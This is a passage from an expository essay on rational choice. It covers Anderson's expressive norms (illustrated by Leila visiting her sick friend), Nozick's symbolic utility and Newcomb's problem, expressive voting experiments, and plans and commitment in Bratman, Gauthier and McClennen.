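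Expressing an attitude in this sense is different from acting out of emotion. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse thinks that acts such as jumping for joy when one's team scores are intentional, although the person sees nothing that counts in favour of doing them. Anderson's theory, by contrast, concerns acts that people do for reasons. A daughter who visits her mother to keep her company expresses love even if she feels tired and irritable all evening. An emotion can also cause behaviour that does not express it. Anderson and Pildes mention people with narcolepsy who fall asleep when they get excited, though their sleep does not express excitement.

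### Visiting a sick friend

Suppose Leila is deciding whether to spend the evening with her friend Sam, who is in hospital. She could apply Anderson's theory as follows, though the theory itself is not a list of instructions.

1. She asks which attitudes the people and things involved merit from her. Sam is her friend, so he merits a friend's concern and loyalty.
2. She pairs each thing she could do with a goal she might have in doing it.
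3. She rejects any pair in which a good friend would not accept the goal as a reason for the act.
4. She checks whether the remaining acts have side effects that count decisively against them.
5. She does one of the acts that are left, for a reason she has accepted.

| Act | Goal | Would a good friend accept this reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | To keep Sam company | Yes |
| Visit | To meet Sam's employer, who might offer her a job | No |
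| Stay at home | To avoid infecting Sam | Yes, if she is ill |
| Stay at home | To avoid a dreary evening | No |

If Leila is well, she should visit Sam to keep him company. If she has flu, she should stay at home.

But Leila may not be able to choose which reason moves her. If she has flu and is also delighted to have an excuse, she should still stay at home, even if her real motive is to avoid the ward. Anderson and Pildes accept this, noting that it would be wrong to avoid one's mother out of callousness, but that this does not mean one ought to visit her, because one might be infectious. The theory therefore gives separate verdicts on what Leila does and why she does it, and only the first can settle where she should spend the evening.

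Someone who maximises good outcomes will often agree with Anderson about what to do. Suppose Leila's visit would raise Sam's well-being by 5, while the dreary ward would lower hers by 2. A maximiser of their total well-being would visit, because the total rises by 3, but would stay away if sure to infect Sam. Anderson and Pildes also think ignoring consequences is absurd, because we express concern for people largely by pursuing what is good for them.

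The verdicts differ over goods that friendship excludes from consideration. If the ward is so dreary that Leila loses 6 by visiting, the total falls by 1 and the maximiser stays at home. Leila still goes, because a friend does not count dreariness as a reason to stay away. If hospitals gave her panic attacks, that would be a different reason, and a good friend might accept it. If a lonely stranger in the next ward would gain 6 from a visit, the maximiser visits the stranger, but Leila still visits Sam.

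Leila is not trying to maximise friendship, though one could reproduce these choices by giving extra weight to friends and none to dreariness. Suppose that by missing her own visit she could persuade two other people to visit friends they had neglected. If the proper expression of friendship were her goal, two such visits would be better than one. Anderson and Pildes reject this reading and compare expressive norms to the rules of grammar. A speaker follows those rules while trying to say something, not to increase the number of grammatical sentences in the world. As with Clara's promises, a theorist could devise a ranking that fits Leila's refusal to miss her own visit, but it would not explain the refusal.

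### Why the attitudes do not add up to a ranking

Two attitudes can sometimes call for different actions. In *An Expressive Theory of Contract* (1998), Gillian Hadfield imagines someone at a concert who could leave early to meet a friend for a drink. If she values both only for the pleasure they give, she can compare the pleasures. If she also admires the musician, she has to consider whether leaving would be consistent with that admiration, and if she respects her friend, whether staying would be consistent with that respect. Economists ask how much she values each option. Anderson also asks in what way she values it, since admiration and respect are not amounts of the same thing.

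In another passage that Piper quotes, Anderson concludes that it makes no sense to maximise the values of goods that have no common measure. This is true if maximising means adding up those values. But a person can rank two options without measuring them on a common scale, just as she can rank two novels without scoring their merit. So the lack of a common measure does not by itself show that a person's preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory.

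A better argument is that expressive norms apply to reasons, and a person can have different reasons when choosing between the same end results. Suppose Leila has £1,000 and can only reach the hospital to visit Sam by taking a £200 taxi. She decides not to go, since Sam would understand. On another evening she has £800 and can walk there, but a colleague who wants her help offers her £200 to skip the visit. She refuses because she thinks taking the money would treat her friendship as something for sale. On both evenings she chooses between visiting Sam and ending up with £800, and not visiting him and ending up with £1,000. She makes opposite choices, so no single strict ranking of those end results fits both. A defender of expected utility can reply, as in the case of Nora's mangoes, that selling a visit is a different outcome from saving the fare. This makes her choices consistent, but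 it relies on Anderson's norms to decide which outcomes count as different.

Anderson handles conflicts case by case. The considerations a person should use to justify her choice depend on the context, and what it makes sense to do now depends on what she has done before. Hadfield points out that walking out may be fine at an open-air festival but rude in an elegant concert hall. Talking to other people can help, because they may persuade her that she has misunderstood what leaving would mean. Piper reports that Anderson thinks either of two options is rationally permissible if both make adequate sense of what the person values, even if they do so in very different ways.

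This leaves a lot to judgement, because the concert-goer could describe the evening in whichever way favours what she already wants to do. Anderson's safeguard is that other people must also be able to make sense of her description, but tolerant friends may accept nearly anything she says.

The theory also limits what we can infer from a choice. Hadfield discusses an English case, *Barclays Bank v. O'Brien*, in which a wife signed a mortgage on the family home to guarantee her husband's business debts. She had not read the document, and her husband had understated the risk. In cases like this, a wife may sign to show love or support, or out of fear, without weighing the financial risk. We can then infer little from her signature about how she ranks the possible futures. Hadfield argues that "she chose" is therefore not enough to justify enforcing a contract, and that courts need a further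 reason, such as the bank's reasonable reliance on the signature.

### Whether expression needs a public

In 1996, the journal *Ethics* published critiques of Anderson's book by Nicholas Sturgeon and Adrian Piper, together with Anderson's replies. Piper first objected to the claim that a person can value something in a particular way only in a society with norms for valuing it that way. Piper takes this to mean that nobody can love or admire someone without acting in ways that others could recognise as love or admiration. She thinks this is right about honouring people, which, like promising, depends on public rituals, but wrong about most other attitudes.

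Anderson's example is a television advertisement in which a man gives a woman a jewellery box over a candlelit dinner. She opens it expecting a ring and finds a ceramic pin with a clown's face. He might have meant that he is a clown and is giving himself to her, or that they should keep their sense of humour now that things are getting serious. He obviously values her, but the gift fails to show her in what way.

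Piper also found an inconsistency in Anderson's theory. Anderson holds that if a society lacks norms for expressing attitudes that its members endorse on reflection, the members should invent some. But if they can have those attitudes before the norms exist, conforming to the norms cannot be a condition of having the attitudes.

In their later restatement of the theory, Anderson and Pildes distinguish expressing an attitude, which only requires manifesting it in speech or action, from communicating it, which requires intending other people to recognise it. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to steal, though she isn't trying to communicate it. Anderson and Pildes drew this distinction in reply to the legal scholar Matthew Adler, who agreed that they had meant something different by "expression" than he had. They also allow that a lover may express his feelings so clumsily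 that he drives the other person away, so the man with the clown pin can love the woman and still express it badly.

The inconsistency is harder to remove. Anderson and Pildes describe attitudes as potentialities that people fully realise only by expressing them. On this view, someone could have an attitude in an incomplete form and invent a way to express it. But accepting this means conceding Piper's point that attitudes can come before the norms. Leila can still use the theory. She needs a public standard for whether she is *treating* Sam as a friend, and she can have one even if she felt affection for him before she had any idea how to show it.

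Anderson and Pildes insist on a public standard because people can be wrong about what their acts express. Teenagers who sound a car horn at night only to call a friend are still being inconsiderate to the neighbours. A book reviewer may interpret a novel in ways that make its author look simple-minded, without noticing her own contempt for him. If sincere intentions determined what an act expresses, neither the teenagers nor the reviewer could be at fault.

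### One standard for many values

Piper's second objection is to how Anderson decides which attitudes are rational. For Anderson, an attitude makes sense if people would endorse it from a common point of view that they try to reach by exchanging reasons. Piper lists seven conditions that the discussion has to meet. For example, it must not exclude anyone competent to take part, everyone must have equal authority to criticise, and participants must apply reasons consistently and have ways of introducing new kinds of reason.

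Piper imagines a man who grew up in one culture and now divides his life between two others. All three have rejected him. He knows each better than any of its members do, and he has come to value solitude, silence and the confrontation with his own mortality. He counts the isolation of such a life in its favour, though other people count it as a reason against. He has concluded that they will never understand him, so he doesn't bother to join the discussion. Piper maintains that his values are rational because he can explain them by his experiences, he can cite them as reasons for what he does, and his values and experiences fit together. She asks why a pluralist about value should need a single, global standard of rationality.

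Anderson has a fairly good answer to the example. Her standard is hypothetical, so it does not matter that the man's neighbours would not listen. They also do not have to want solitude themselves, because Anderson allows that different people can rationally adopt incompatible ideals. They only have to see that his way of valuing solitude makes sense for him. Piper expects her readers to see this once she has described his life, which suggests that his values might meet Anderson's standard.

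The general complaint is more serious, because the method of justification itself incorporates values, including openness to criticism and a willingness to seek agreement. A person who rejects these has no reason to accept its results. Still, there is no contradiction in using one method for many kinds of value, just as a court can apply the same rules of evidence to very different crimes. But Piper's alternative is very permissive. A bigot could explain his hatreds by his experiences, cite them as reasons and hold them consistently. Piper acknowledges that meeting her conditions does not make someone's values morally acceptable, so she would need other grounds for criticising him.

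### Unjust norms

A 1995 *Hypatia* review of Anderson's book argues that her social account of rationality cannot rule out racism as neatly as she sometimes implies, although the reviewer thinks this failure lets the theory account for racism's complexity. Piper's later book, *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, adds that values rooted in social conformity can leave a community stuck in habits of unreflective corruption.

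The conditions on discussion give Anderson a partial defence. A group that justified its contempt for a minority without letting members of that minority speak would break the rule against excluding competent people. But the group could avoid breaking the rule by declaring them incompetent. Members of the minority might also take part and endorse their own low status because they grew up with it. To exclude these cases, Anderson would have to say more about what makes someone competent and when agreement is free, and she might have to rely on a prior claim that people are equals.

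Public standards can also expose injustice. Anderson and Pildes consider legislators who deny Black citizens the vote to please white constituents but feel no contempt themselves. The law still expresses contempt, so the legislators cannot excuse themselves by saying they feel none.

The attitude a person merits is distinct from the local conventions for showing it. If people in Leila's town show respect by shaking hands, she can express respect that way even though the gesture is arbitrary. If they shake hands only with men, following the convention would express disrespect for women, so she has a reason to break it, though some people may misunderstand her. Anderson tells people to invent new norms in this situation. Piper's point also matters most here, because Leila must be able to respect women before her neighbours have a settled way of showing that respect.

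### What a formal version would need

The principle about taking goals as reasons is precise enough to model formally. Let (A, G) be the intention to do A in order to achieve G. For each attitude that someone or something merits from Leila, the model lists the intentions that the attitude's norms rule out in the present context. An intention is acceptable if it is on none of the lists, and Leila may do A if at least one acceptable intention contains A.

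This is similar to Sen's permissibility function, except that it filters pairs of acts and goals instead of filtering acts. It also covers only half of what friendship involves. Leila has to count Sam's loneliness as a reason to visit, as well as ignoring the dreariness of the ward. To apply a complete version, she would need the following inputs:

- the attitudes that each person and thing merits from her, given her relationships and ideals;
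- the goals that each attitude requires, allows or forbids her to count as reasons for each act;
- the facts that fix what an act expresses, such as local conventions and what she has done before;
- a rule for deciding when side effects are decisive and what to do when attitudes conflict.

Anderson and Pildes describe the form of the second input and give many examples of it, but no complete list. They leave the last input mostly to judgement. Dietrich and List's model of choice, which explained Nora's behaviour by the properties that motivate her, could represent much of the third input. But it places every combination of properties in one ranking, and Anderson's account of conflicts does not use such a ranking.

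The missing rule matters more under uncertainty. Suppose Leila is infectious with probability p, and infecting Sam would reduce his well-being by 50. In the original figures, the visit adds 5 to Sam's well-being and takes 2 from Leila's, so a maximiser of total well-being values it at 3 − 50p and goes if p is below 0.06. The norm "Count the risk of infecting him as a reason to stay away" does not specify how large the risk must be to keep Leila at home, although 0.001 would be a feeble excuse and visiting at 0.5 would be reckless.

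Leila can fill the gap by asking what would be best for Sam. A visit is worth 5 − 50p to him, so she should go if p is below 0.1. If p is between 0.06 and 0.1, she goes but the maximiser of the total stays at home, because only he counts the dreary evening. Leila is also maximising expected utility, but only over the considerations that friendship allows her to count. She can do this because the company and the infection both affect Sam. If the person at risk were an elderly stranger in the next bed, she would have to weigh her loyalty to Sam against her concern for the stranger, and Anderson's theory provides no relative weights for the two.

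## Giving symbolic value a weight in the decision

In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed giving a number to the value an act has because of what it stands for, apart from what it causes or indicates. He called this value *symbolic utility*, and had already discussed it in lectures published as *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (1991). For each act, he weights its symbolic utility and two versions of its expected utility, then adds the three together. He recommends the act with the highest total, or *decision-value*.

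### Causes, evidence and symbols

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* expresses an act's expected utility in terms of the probability of each state *if* the agent performs the act. Nozick's two versions of expected utility differ in what this "if" means. Evidential expected utility (EEU) uses the probability of the state given that she performs the act, so it treats the act as evidence about the state. Causal expected utility (CEU) counts only the act's influence on the state.

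Suppose a gene both inclines people towards a certain career and gives them a disease. Choosing the career is then evidence of having the disease, so the choice has a lower EEU. Its CEU is no lower, because choosing another career would not change anyone's genes.

The causal answer seems right here, but Newcomb's problem is harder. Someone who predicts people's choices with 99 per cent accuracy sets out two boxes. The small box contains $1,000. The large one contains $1 million if he predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if he predicted that you would take both. If utility is proportional to money, taking only the large box has an EEU of 990,000, and taking both has an EEU of 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 11,000. But he has already filled the large box or left it empty, so you get $1,000 more by taking both in either case, and taking both has a CEU that is 1,000 higher.

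Nozick noticed that people who would take both boxes are reluctant to do so for an extra $1, and that people who would take only the large box become uneasy if the small one contains $900,000. He concluded that the evidential and causal principles both have some force. If the small box contains $x, taking only the large box is better by $(980,000 − x) on the evidential principle and worse by $x on the causal one. Someone who weights the two equally should therefore take only the large box if x is below 490,000.

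This explains the wavering, but it requires strange weights. To take both boxes in the original problem, a person would have to give the evidential principle about a thousandth of the total weight or less. Nozick lets the weights vary with the type of decision, which makes the theory easier to fit to people's choices but harder to test.

Nozick introduced symbolic utility through Freud's account of neurosis. For a compulsive hand-washer, washing symbolises removing guilt, and he values it as he would value being free of guilt. Nozick thinks many healthier acts also get value from what they symbolise, including romantic gestures and efforts to save a trapped miner. One sign of a symbolic motive is that people persist with an act despite strong evidence that it does not have the effects they claim for it. He suggests that some anti-drug measures survive because they symbolise reducing drug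 use.

Anderson's expressive norms tell Leila which reasons to ignore, whereas symbolic utility is an amount she can trade off against other things.

### Decision-value in the prisoner's dilemma

The formula is

DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A) + Ws × SU(A)

where SU is symbolic utility and the W terms are the weights. Suppose a player in the standard game thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the other player will cooperate. Because she takes him to be like her, she would raise this to 0.8 on learning that she was going to cooperate herself, and lower it to 0.2 on learning that she was going to defect. To her, cooperating stands for being a cooperative person, which is worth s, and defecting stands for nothing.

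| | Weight | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEU | 0.5 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 |
| EEU | 0.3 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 | 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 |
| SU | 0.2 | s | 0 |
| Decision-value | | 1.47 + 0.2s | 1.73 |

She cooperates if s is above 1.3. If she thought her choice was no evidence about his, EEU would favour defecting by 1, just as CEU does, and she would cooperate only if s were above 4.

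Higher stakes also raise the threshold. If all the payoffs were ten times as large, s would have to be above 13, so someone who values being cooperative at 2 would cooperate in the original game and defect in the larger one. Nozick accepts that symbolic value does not guarantee cooperation. He also allows that defecting can have symbolic value, since to some people it stands for being rational and unsentimental. In a repeated game, cooperating may lose its meaning, because it becomes a weaker and weaker sign of being a cooperative person if the other player keeps defecting.

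### Whether symbolic value is one more consequence

Nozick denies that we can capture symbolic utility by adding a fixed amount to both payoffs from cooperating, as the observer did for promise-keeping. One reason is that symbolic utility does not combine with probabilities in the usual way, so a one in ten chance of reaching a goal need not have a tenth of the goal's symbolic value. A rescue attempt with a one in ten chance of success can symbolise refusing to abandon the miner as fully as one that is sure to succeed. But someone who repays a debt with a lottery ticket that has a one in ten chance of covering it has not honoured even a tenth of her obligation.

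Nozick thinks certainty can also have symbolic value, which might explain the common preferences in Allais's problem. On average, L1 pays $9 more than L2, and L3 pays $9 more than L4. Suppose someone goes by average winnings but adds $10 for the symbolic value of being certain of $2,400. She will choose L2 over L1 and L3 over L4, as many people do. The wish to avoid regret also explains these choices, so they alone are not evidence of symbolic value.

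A defender of expected utility can reply that the rescuer values having tried to save the miner. Trying guarantees this outcome, so its full value belongs in the calculation even if the attempt will probably fail. Nozick answers that an act's meaning depends on the alternatives. Cooperating stands for being a cooperative person only because defecting would have benefited the player more, so we can't add the same symbolic value for cooperating in every game. But we can include the alternatives in the description of the outcome, as with Nora's last mango.

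Nozick also argues that counting an act's symbolic value among its consequences changes the reasons for doing it, which may change its value again. For example, helping a friend in order to have been loyal may be worth less than helping him out of loyalty. This is a good objection to telling people to deliberate by listing symbolic benefits, but it is less effective against an observer who only wants to describe a person's choices as if the person gave symbolic value a weight.

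### Choosing the weights

Like Buchak's theory of risk, Nozick's formula departs from expected utility but still maximises a single objective. It also requires a rate of exchange between different kinds of value. With the weights in the table, 1 unit of symbolic utility is worth 0.4 units of CEU, so the player can always compare being cooperative with being paid.

It is unclear what determines this rate. Nozick first presents the weights as degrees of confidence in rival principles. That makes sense for CEU and EEU, which are competing answers to the same question, but symbolic utility does not answer that question. He then treats the weights as measuring the legitimate force of each principle, and says he would welcome a theory that restricted the weights.

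He does suggest that the weights could depend on the kind of world the agent lives in, and imagines pills that would make people always follow one principle. In a world full of Newcomb problems with large prizes, even the causal principle would recommend taking the evidential pill, because future predictors would then fill the large box. In a world full of choices like the career and disease case, the evidential principle would recommend the causal pill.

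This test cannot set the weight on symbolic utility. Judging a symbolic pill only by its effects treats symbolic value as just a means to other things, and Nozick denies that we have to treat it that way. But if we count what taking the pill symbolises, we already need a weight. We cannot infer the weight from choices either, because a symbolic utility of 2 with a weight of 0.2 has the same effect as a symbolic utility of 0.4 with a weight of 1. Nozick's most practical advice is that if a symbolic act has terrible effects, a rational person will look for another act that stands for much the same thing without those effects.

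### Voting when one ballot rarely matters

Elections seem to offer a way to measure expressive value, because other reasons to vote a particular way are often weak. In *Democracy and Decision* (1993), Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky argue that people often vote to express support for something, much as fans cheer for a team, and that they are free to do this because one ballot rarely decides the result.

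Suppose a voter would be better off by B if a proposal failed, but would get a value of E from expressing support for it. Let p be the probability that her vote is decisive. Voting for the proposal costs her pB on average, so she votes for it if

E > pB.

The economist Gordon Tullock had described such a case in 1971. Someone who would not give $100 to charity might vote to tax everyone $100 and donate the proceeds. If she alone decided, E would have to be worth more than $100 to her, but if p is 0.01, it only has to be worth more than $1. *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting* (Tyran and Wagner, 2016) cites an estimate that a vote in the 2008 American presidential election had, on average, a 1 in 60 million chance of being decisive. At those odds, the chance of bringing about a result worth $10,000 to a voter is worth about a sixtieth of a cent to her.

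This theory is simpler than Nozick's. E is a benefit the voter is sure to get from marking the ballot, and she maximises ordinary expected utility. But a large electorate keeps the expected loss from expressive voting small only if she cares mainly about herself. If the wrong result would cost each of 300 million people $100, and she counts their losses equally with her own, pB is $500.

People can all support a proposal that harms them, because each gets satisfaction from supporting it and is unlikely to decide the outcome. Suppose 1,000 people would each lose $100 if a proposal passed, each would get $1 worth of satisfaction from supporting it, and each thinks their chance of being decisive is 0.001. The expected loss from supporting it is only 10 cents each, so they all support it, it passes, and each ends up $99 worse off. Hillman (2009) regards expressive behaviour as a social problem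 because it can cause this kind of harm, both to the people expressing themselves and to others.

### Testing the low-cost theory

If Brennan and Lomasky are right, people should vote more generously when their votes are less likely to affect the outcome. *Voting when money and morals conflict* (Tyran, 2004) tested this in classroom experiments with 220 participants. Each received about $10 and voted on a proposal to donate the money to charity. If too few approved, everyone kept their money. If enough approved, either everyone had to donate or only those who had voted for the proposal did, depending on the version of the experiment. Tyran varied the share of votes needed from 1 to 99 per cent and asked participants how they expected the others to vote.

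Suppose the proposal needs half the votes and would bind everyone. A voter who expects 10 or 90 per cent of the others to approve is unlikely to affect the result, so she should be more willing to support it than one who expects a close vote. The results did not fit this prediction, because people were more likely to approve the more approval they expected from others. Tyran and Wagner interpret this as a wish to be on the winning side, which is also an expressive motive but does not depend on the cost of expression. Another possibility is that people who wanted to donate assumed that others were like them, so their own votes shaped their expectations.

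Bischoff and Egbert (2013) reduced this problem by giving participants different information about approval rates in previous votes. Across eight referendums and 418 participants, they found evidence for both the low-cost theory and following the crowd. People also voted more often for charities they thought important, which suggests that they cared about the result.

Other experiments also produced mixed results. Carter and Guerette (1992) varied the probability that a person's decision to donate would count, and found no clear support for the theory. Fischer (1996) had 82 students vote under several rules on whether one of them would keep 200 Australian dollars or give it to charity. Whether a vote could affect the result made no significant difference among all 82 students. It did make a difference among the 20 who changed their votes between rules, but these students were selected because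 their votes changed.

Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009), in *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, found better evidence for the theory. They put 104 participants in groups of 4 to 24. Active voters could pay a small fee to vote for either an option that gave them more money or a fairer one, or they could abstain for free. The experimenters drew one active voter at random and carried out that person's choice, so everyone knew the probability of being decisive, which ranged from 9 to 100 per cent. Votes for the fair option became more common as the probability fell, although fewer than half of those who voted chose it. A real election spreads responsibility among voters, but Tyran and Wagner point out that this procedure makes one person wholly responsible for the result, which may encourage ethical choices.

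Even a clear effect could be due to careless voting. When a vote will almost certainly not change the result, a selfish person loses little by voting carelessly, and some careless votes will look generous. An experimenter can check for this by adding an option that nobody has a good reason to choose, as Shayo and Harel did in 2012. In *Expressive voting and political ideology in a laboratory democracy*, Wiese and Jong-A-Pin (2017) varied the size of the electorate and again found mixed results. The experiments show that people often vote against their financial interests, but not that they do so mainly because their vote is unlikely to cost them money.

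### The burned ballots

Anderson objects to the expressive account of voting. She argues that if voters only wanted to express themselves, they would not care whether officials counted their ballots or burned them, but nobody would value marking ballots that would go uncounted. She thinks voters value taking part in a group's decision, which fits her view that people can reason as members of a group.

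A defender of the expressive account can distinguish between a vote that is counted and a vote that decides the election. Marking a ballot may express support only if it adds to the candidate's total, just as signing a petition expresses support only if the organisers keep the signatures. E would then be zero if officials burned the ballots uncounted, but could be large even if p were zero. Nozick's theory allows for this, since an act's meaning depends on its circumstances.

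Some French voters have faced a situation close to p = 0. Tyran and Wagner describe research by Morton and colleagues (2015) on presidential elections in which people in overseas territories could vote after learning about mainland exit polls. The news reduced turnout by about 11 per cent, but many people voted anyway and evidently did not need a real chance of deciding the result. However, officials still counted their ballots, so the voters' behaviour is also consistent with Anderson's view. These voters may also have cared about the margin of victory, which every counted vote changes by one.

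Anderson's objection therefore refutes the idea that marking a ballot is valuable whatever happens to it, but not the idea that people vote to express support. It also weakens the comparison with cheering, since a fan may enjoy shouting at a television even though the players cannot hear. If voters want their support to count towards a shared decision, a theory of voting needs to explain why, and "E" only names the value they place on this.

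The economist Shaun Hargreaves Heap uses "expressive" differently. In *Rationality in Economics* (1989), he distinguishes expressive rationality from instrumental rationality, which means finding good means to given ends. People are expressively rational when they try to make sense of which ends are worth having and act in ways that express their answers. Brennan and Lomasky's voter already knows what she supports and gets some satisfaction from supporting it. Hargreaves Heap's voter may be unsure whether she is the kind of person who puts her country, her class or her conscience first, and may use the election to work it out. Until she has done so, she has no settled value of E to compare with pB, and no symbolic utility to weigh in Nozick's formula.

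## Plans and promises that bind later choices

A voter who has worked out which cause she puts first may still find, on a wet polling day, that she would rather stay at home. She could guard against this beforehand by offering to drive a neighbour to the polling station, which would make staying at home embarrassing. Or she could leave herself free to stay at home, and go because she had decided to. Writers on choice over time call both "commitment", though neither is commitment in Sen's sense. Only the first is easy to reconcile with maximising expected utility.

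### Removing options

The economist Thomas Schelling and the social theorist Jon Elster studied people who bind themselves in advance. Elster's example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens sing but expected their song to lure him into danger. He told his crew to tie him to the mast and keep him there if he tried to get free.

Most people who bind themselves are guarding against impatience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), psychological experiments suggest that people and other animals discount future rewards in a way that can reverse their preferences as a reward gets close. Suppose a saver divides the value of any reward by 1 plus the number of days until she gets it. She can have a treat worth 6 on day 10 or a reward worth 10 on day 13.

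| | Treat | Larger reward |
|---|---|---|
| Value on day 0 | 6/11 = 0.55 | 10/14 = 0.71 |
| Value on day 10 | 6 | 10/4 = 2.5 |

On day 0 she plans to wait, but on day 10 she takes the treat. If she foresees this, she can put the money in an account with a penalty for early withdrawal, which makes the treat less attractive, or in one that allows no withdrawals, which makes it unavailable. Someone who hates breaking promises could instead promise a friend that she will save.

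A person who restricts her later choices in advance is maximising according to her present preferences and treating her later self as an obstacle. But if she locks away her savings, she can't reach them in an emergency, and Ulysses' crew would have ignored him even if he had been warning them about a rock.

### Intentions and plans

People often keep to plans without binding themselves. The philosopher Michael Bratman explained how in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He argued that an intention is more than a strong desire, because a person who intends to do something has settled the question of whether to do it. Suppose Imani decides on Monday to visit her sister on Saturday. Her intention then affects her thinking in three ways.

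1. She stops asking whether to go and starts asking how, so she looks up trains.
2. She uses the intention to filter later options. When a friend invites her to a concert on Saturday, she declines because she can't do both, without comparing the concert with the visit.
3. She does not reopen the question unless something important changes, such as her sister falling ill.

The second step resembles Sen's permissibility function, but Imani's own earlier decisions determine which options she rules out. Bratman argues that people need plans because they have little time to deliberate and must coordinate with others and with their own future selves. A maximiser can accept this argument, since keeping to plans may produce better results than constant recalculation.

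Programmers have built software on this model. *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2015) traces the belief-desire-intention architecture to Bratman's book and a 1991 paper by Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff. A program with this architecture stores beliefs about its surroundings, desires (the outcomes it could pursue) and intentions (the outcomes it has selected). A simple version runs the following loop.

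1. Update the beliefs.
2. List the desires that are now achievable.
3. Select some of them as intentions.
4. Find a stored plan for each intention and carry out the next step.
5. Apply a rule that determines whether to select new intentions or continue with the old ones.

Governatori and colleagues complain that programs of this kind usually fix desires and intentions separately in advance, so an intention can contradict a belief and the program detects the conflict only afterwards. Their system derives intentions from a ranking of options. For example, Alice's first choice for Saturday is to visit John, her second is to visit her parents, and her third is to watch a film. If she believes that John is away, the system removes the first option and makes visiting her parents her intention. If the law forbids visits to John, the system removes that option from her "social intentions", which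 are the ones that violate no norm. This avoids the contradictions but makes the agent more like an ordinary maximiser, which takes the best option available.

Bratman's idea of resisting reconsideration applies at the fifth step of the loop. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, David Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared simulated agents that finished a plan before reconsidering it with agents that reconsidered after every step. The first kind did better in surroundings that changed slowly, and the second in surroundings that changed quickly. This result supports keeping to a plan to save time, but not keeping to it after reconsidering and finding something better.

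### Two farmers

The philosopher David Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, illustrates that harder case with a story adapted from David Hume. Two farmers, here called Hana and Tom, each do better harvesting together than working alone. Hana's crops will be ready next week and Tom's a week later, so Tom has to help first. After the harvest Hana will sell her farm and retire to Florida. She has no reputation to protect and does not care about Tom. With the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma, the possible outcomes are as follows.

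| Tom's choice | Hana's choice | Hana's payoff | Tom's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Helps in return | 3 | 3 |
| Helps | Stays at home | 4 | 0 |
| Does not help | Stays at home | 1 | 1 |

If Tom does not help Hana, she could still help him, but she would get 0. If he helps, he gets 3 when she returns his help and 0 when she does not, so he should help if he thinks the probability that she will return it is above 1/3.

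Before the harvest, Hana can assure Tom that she will help him. Gauthier assumes that she is a poor liar and that Tom is a good judge of sincerity. The outcome then depends on how Hana makes decisions over time.

| Hana's approach | Before the harvest | Tom | When her turn comes | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | She intends to help and says so, without asking whether she will still want to | Helps | She compares 4 with 3 and stays at home | 4 |
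| Sophisticated | She foresees that she would stay at home, so she cannot sincerely say that she will help | Does not help | She harvests alone | 1 |
| Resolute | She decides to help and says so | Helps | She helps, although staying at home would pay 1 more | 3 |

The naive chooser does best here, but only because Tom judges what she intends at the time, not what she will do later. If he could predict that she would recalculate, he would refuse and she would get 1. Hana also could not set out to get 4 this way. As Gauthier points out, she can give a sincere assurance and later break it, but she cannot choose to do both, because an assurance she already meant to break would not be sincere.

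The sophisticated chooser can do better by binding herself. She could leave a deposit with a lawyer, who would give it to Tom if she failed to help. If this lowers her payoff by 0.5, she ends up with 2.5. The arrangement is worth making as long as it lowers her payoff by less than 2.

*Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, an experimental study by John Hey and Gianna Lotito, used people's decisions and the values they put on decision problems to tell the three approaches apart. Most participants were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive ones. Very few were sophisticated, although economists often assume that people look ahead in this way.

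### McClennen's case for resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, identifies two principles behind sophisticated choice. One is to judge options by their consequences. The other, *separability*, is to choose at each point as if one were facing the remaining options for the first time. Suppose someone who had never met Tom could spend a week helping him, for a payoff of 3, or stay at home, for a payoff of 4. She would stay at home if she judged by her own payoff. By separability, Hana should also stay at home after Tom has helped her, because her remaining options have the same payoffs as the stranger's.

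McClennen keeps the first principle and rejects the second. A resolute chooser compares the consequences of whole plans, adopts the best one she can follow, and carries it out. Resolute choice is also a standard defence against money pumps. McClennen argues that a person who accepts separability can't really cooperate with her future self. She can only predict its choices and adjust to them, as she would with a stranger. If Hana accepts separability, she gets 1, or 2.5 by paying for a deposit, when she could have had 3.

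McClennen makes the same argument about institutions. John Rawls had distinguished rules that summarise experience, which people can set aside whenever they see a better option, from rules that define a practice, which people follow without deciding case by case. If citizens treat all rules as summaries of experience, governments have to rely on surveillance and penalties, which use up resources, intrude on privacy, limit freedom and still secure only partial compliance. Everyone would be better off if people kept to the rules voluntarily.

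In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen considers the objection that resolute choice is impossible because people can make resolutions but cannot carry them out. Anyone who tries to be resolute would then end up behaving like a naive chooser. If so, the payoff of 3 was never available, and the sophisticated chooser has lost nothing. But nothing physically prevents Hana from walking over to Tom's farm. Gauthier adds that an act is possible for a rational person if she would do it, or at least might, given sufficient reason. So the objection holds only if Hana has no sufficient reason to help, which is the point in dispute.

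It is less clear that McClennen has shown she does have one. In *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, Piper interprets him as requiring a plan that a person can defend both when she adopts it and when she carries it out. The defence is that coordinating over time saves resources she values at both times. This works well for the saver, who has more money on day 13 if she did not have to pay for a locked account, but less well for Hana. When her turn comes, she has already received Tom's help and saved the cost of a deposit. She can be glad that she was the sort of person Tom could trust and still see that staying at home leaves her 1 better off.

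### Constrained maximisation

Gauthier tried to show in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that being trustworthy benefits the person who is trustworthy. A *straightforward maximiser* always takes the option with the highest expected payoff. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, as long as she expects to do better than she would if nobody cooperated. With everyone else she behaves like a straightforward maximiser.

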